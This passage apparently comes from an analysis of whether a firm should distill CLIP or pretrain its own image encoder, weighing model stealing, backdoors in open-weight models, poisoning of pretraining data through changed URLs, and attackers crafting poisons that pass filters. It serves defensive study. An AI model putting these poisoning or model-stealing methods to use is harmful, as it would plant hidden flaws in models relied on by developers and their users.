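Few firms could pay for the 256,000 GPU-hours used to train CLIP, and pretraining on less data tends to give a worse encoder. Liu, Jia and colleagues found that their stolen copies of encoders outperformed encoders they pretrained on the attacker's small image collection. A firm with a few thousand photos would probably lose more accuracy by pretraining on them than by distilling CLIP.

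A private model also gets less outside scrutiny. Zingg and colleagues note that much of what researchers know about weaknesses in language models, including closed ones, comes from work on open-weight models. If researchers find a backdoor in a popular checkpoint, all its users can learn about it. A firm with its own encoder would have to look for backdoors itself.

But Zingg and colleagues conclude that open data and weights don't meaningfully help people detect poisoned models. Pretraining datasets are too large to inspect closely, and nobody can reliably predict a language model's behaviour from its weights. Detectors that use the weights can find some poisoned models, but so can detectors that only query the model, and both often miss poisoning that doesn't use a trigger.

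They also argue that openness currently helps attackers of language models more than defenders, because a flaw is hard to repair once someone finds it. Light fine-tuning often fails to remove the flaw, full retraining is expensive, and the developer can't recall downloaded copies. A provider that keeps its weights private can at least replace the model for all its customers at once.

Private pretraining gives the seller a new opportunity, because the firm has to collect a large new dataset. A photo that the seller posts today could affect an encoder that the firm pretrains on this year's web, though it is too late to affect CLIP's original training. The seller wouldn't know whether or when the firm would collect a particular photo. But for at least some attacks on language models, the number of poisoned examples needed barely grows with the size of the dataset.

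Using a public dataset wouldn't necessarily avoid this. Developers often publish such datasets as lists of web addresses, and Zingg and colleagues warn that the content at those addresses can change after publication. An attacker who gains control of some of those addresses can replace the original images with poisoned ones before the firm downloads the data.

Filtering helps, but Zingg and colleagues cite evidence that attackers who know how a filter works can craft poisons that pass it. The firm might therefore benefit more from hiding its filter than from hiding its encoder. A filter's thresholds and reference models are much easier to replace than pretrained weights, and the seller usually can't see which photos the filter removed.
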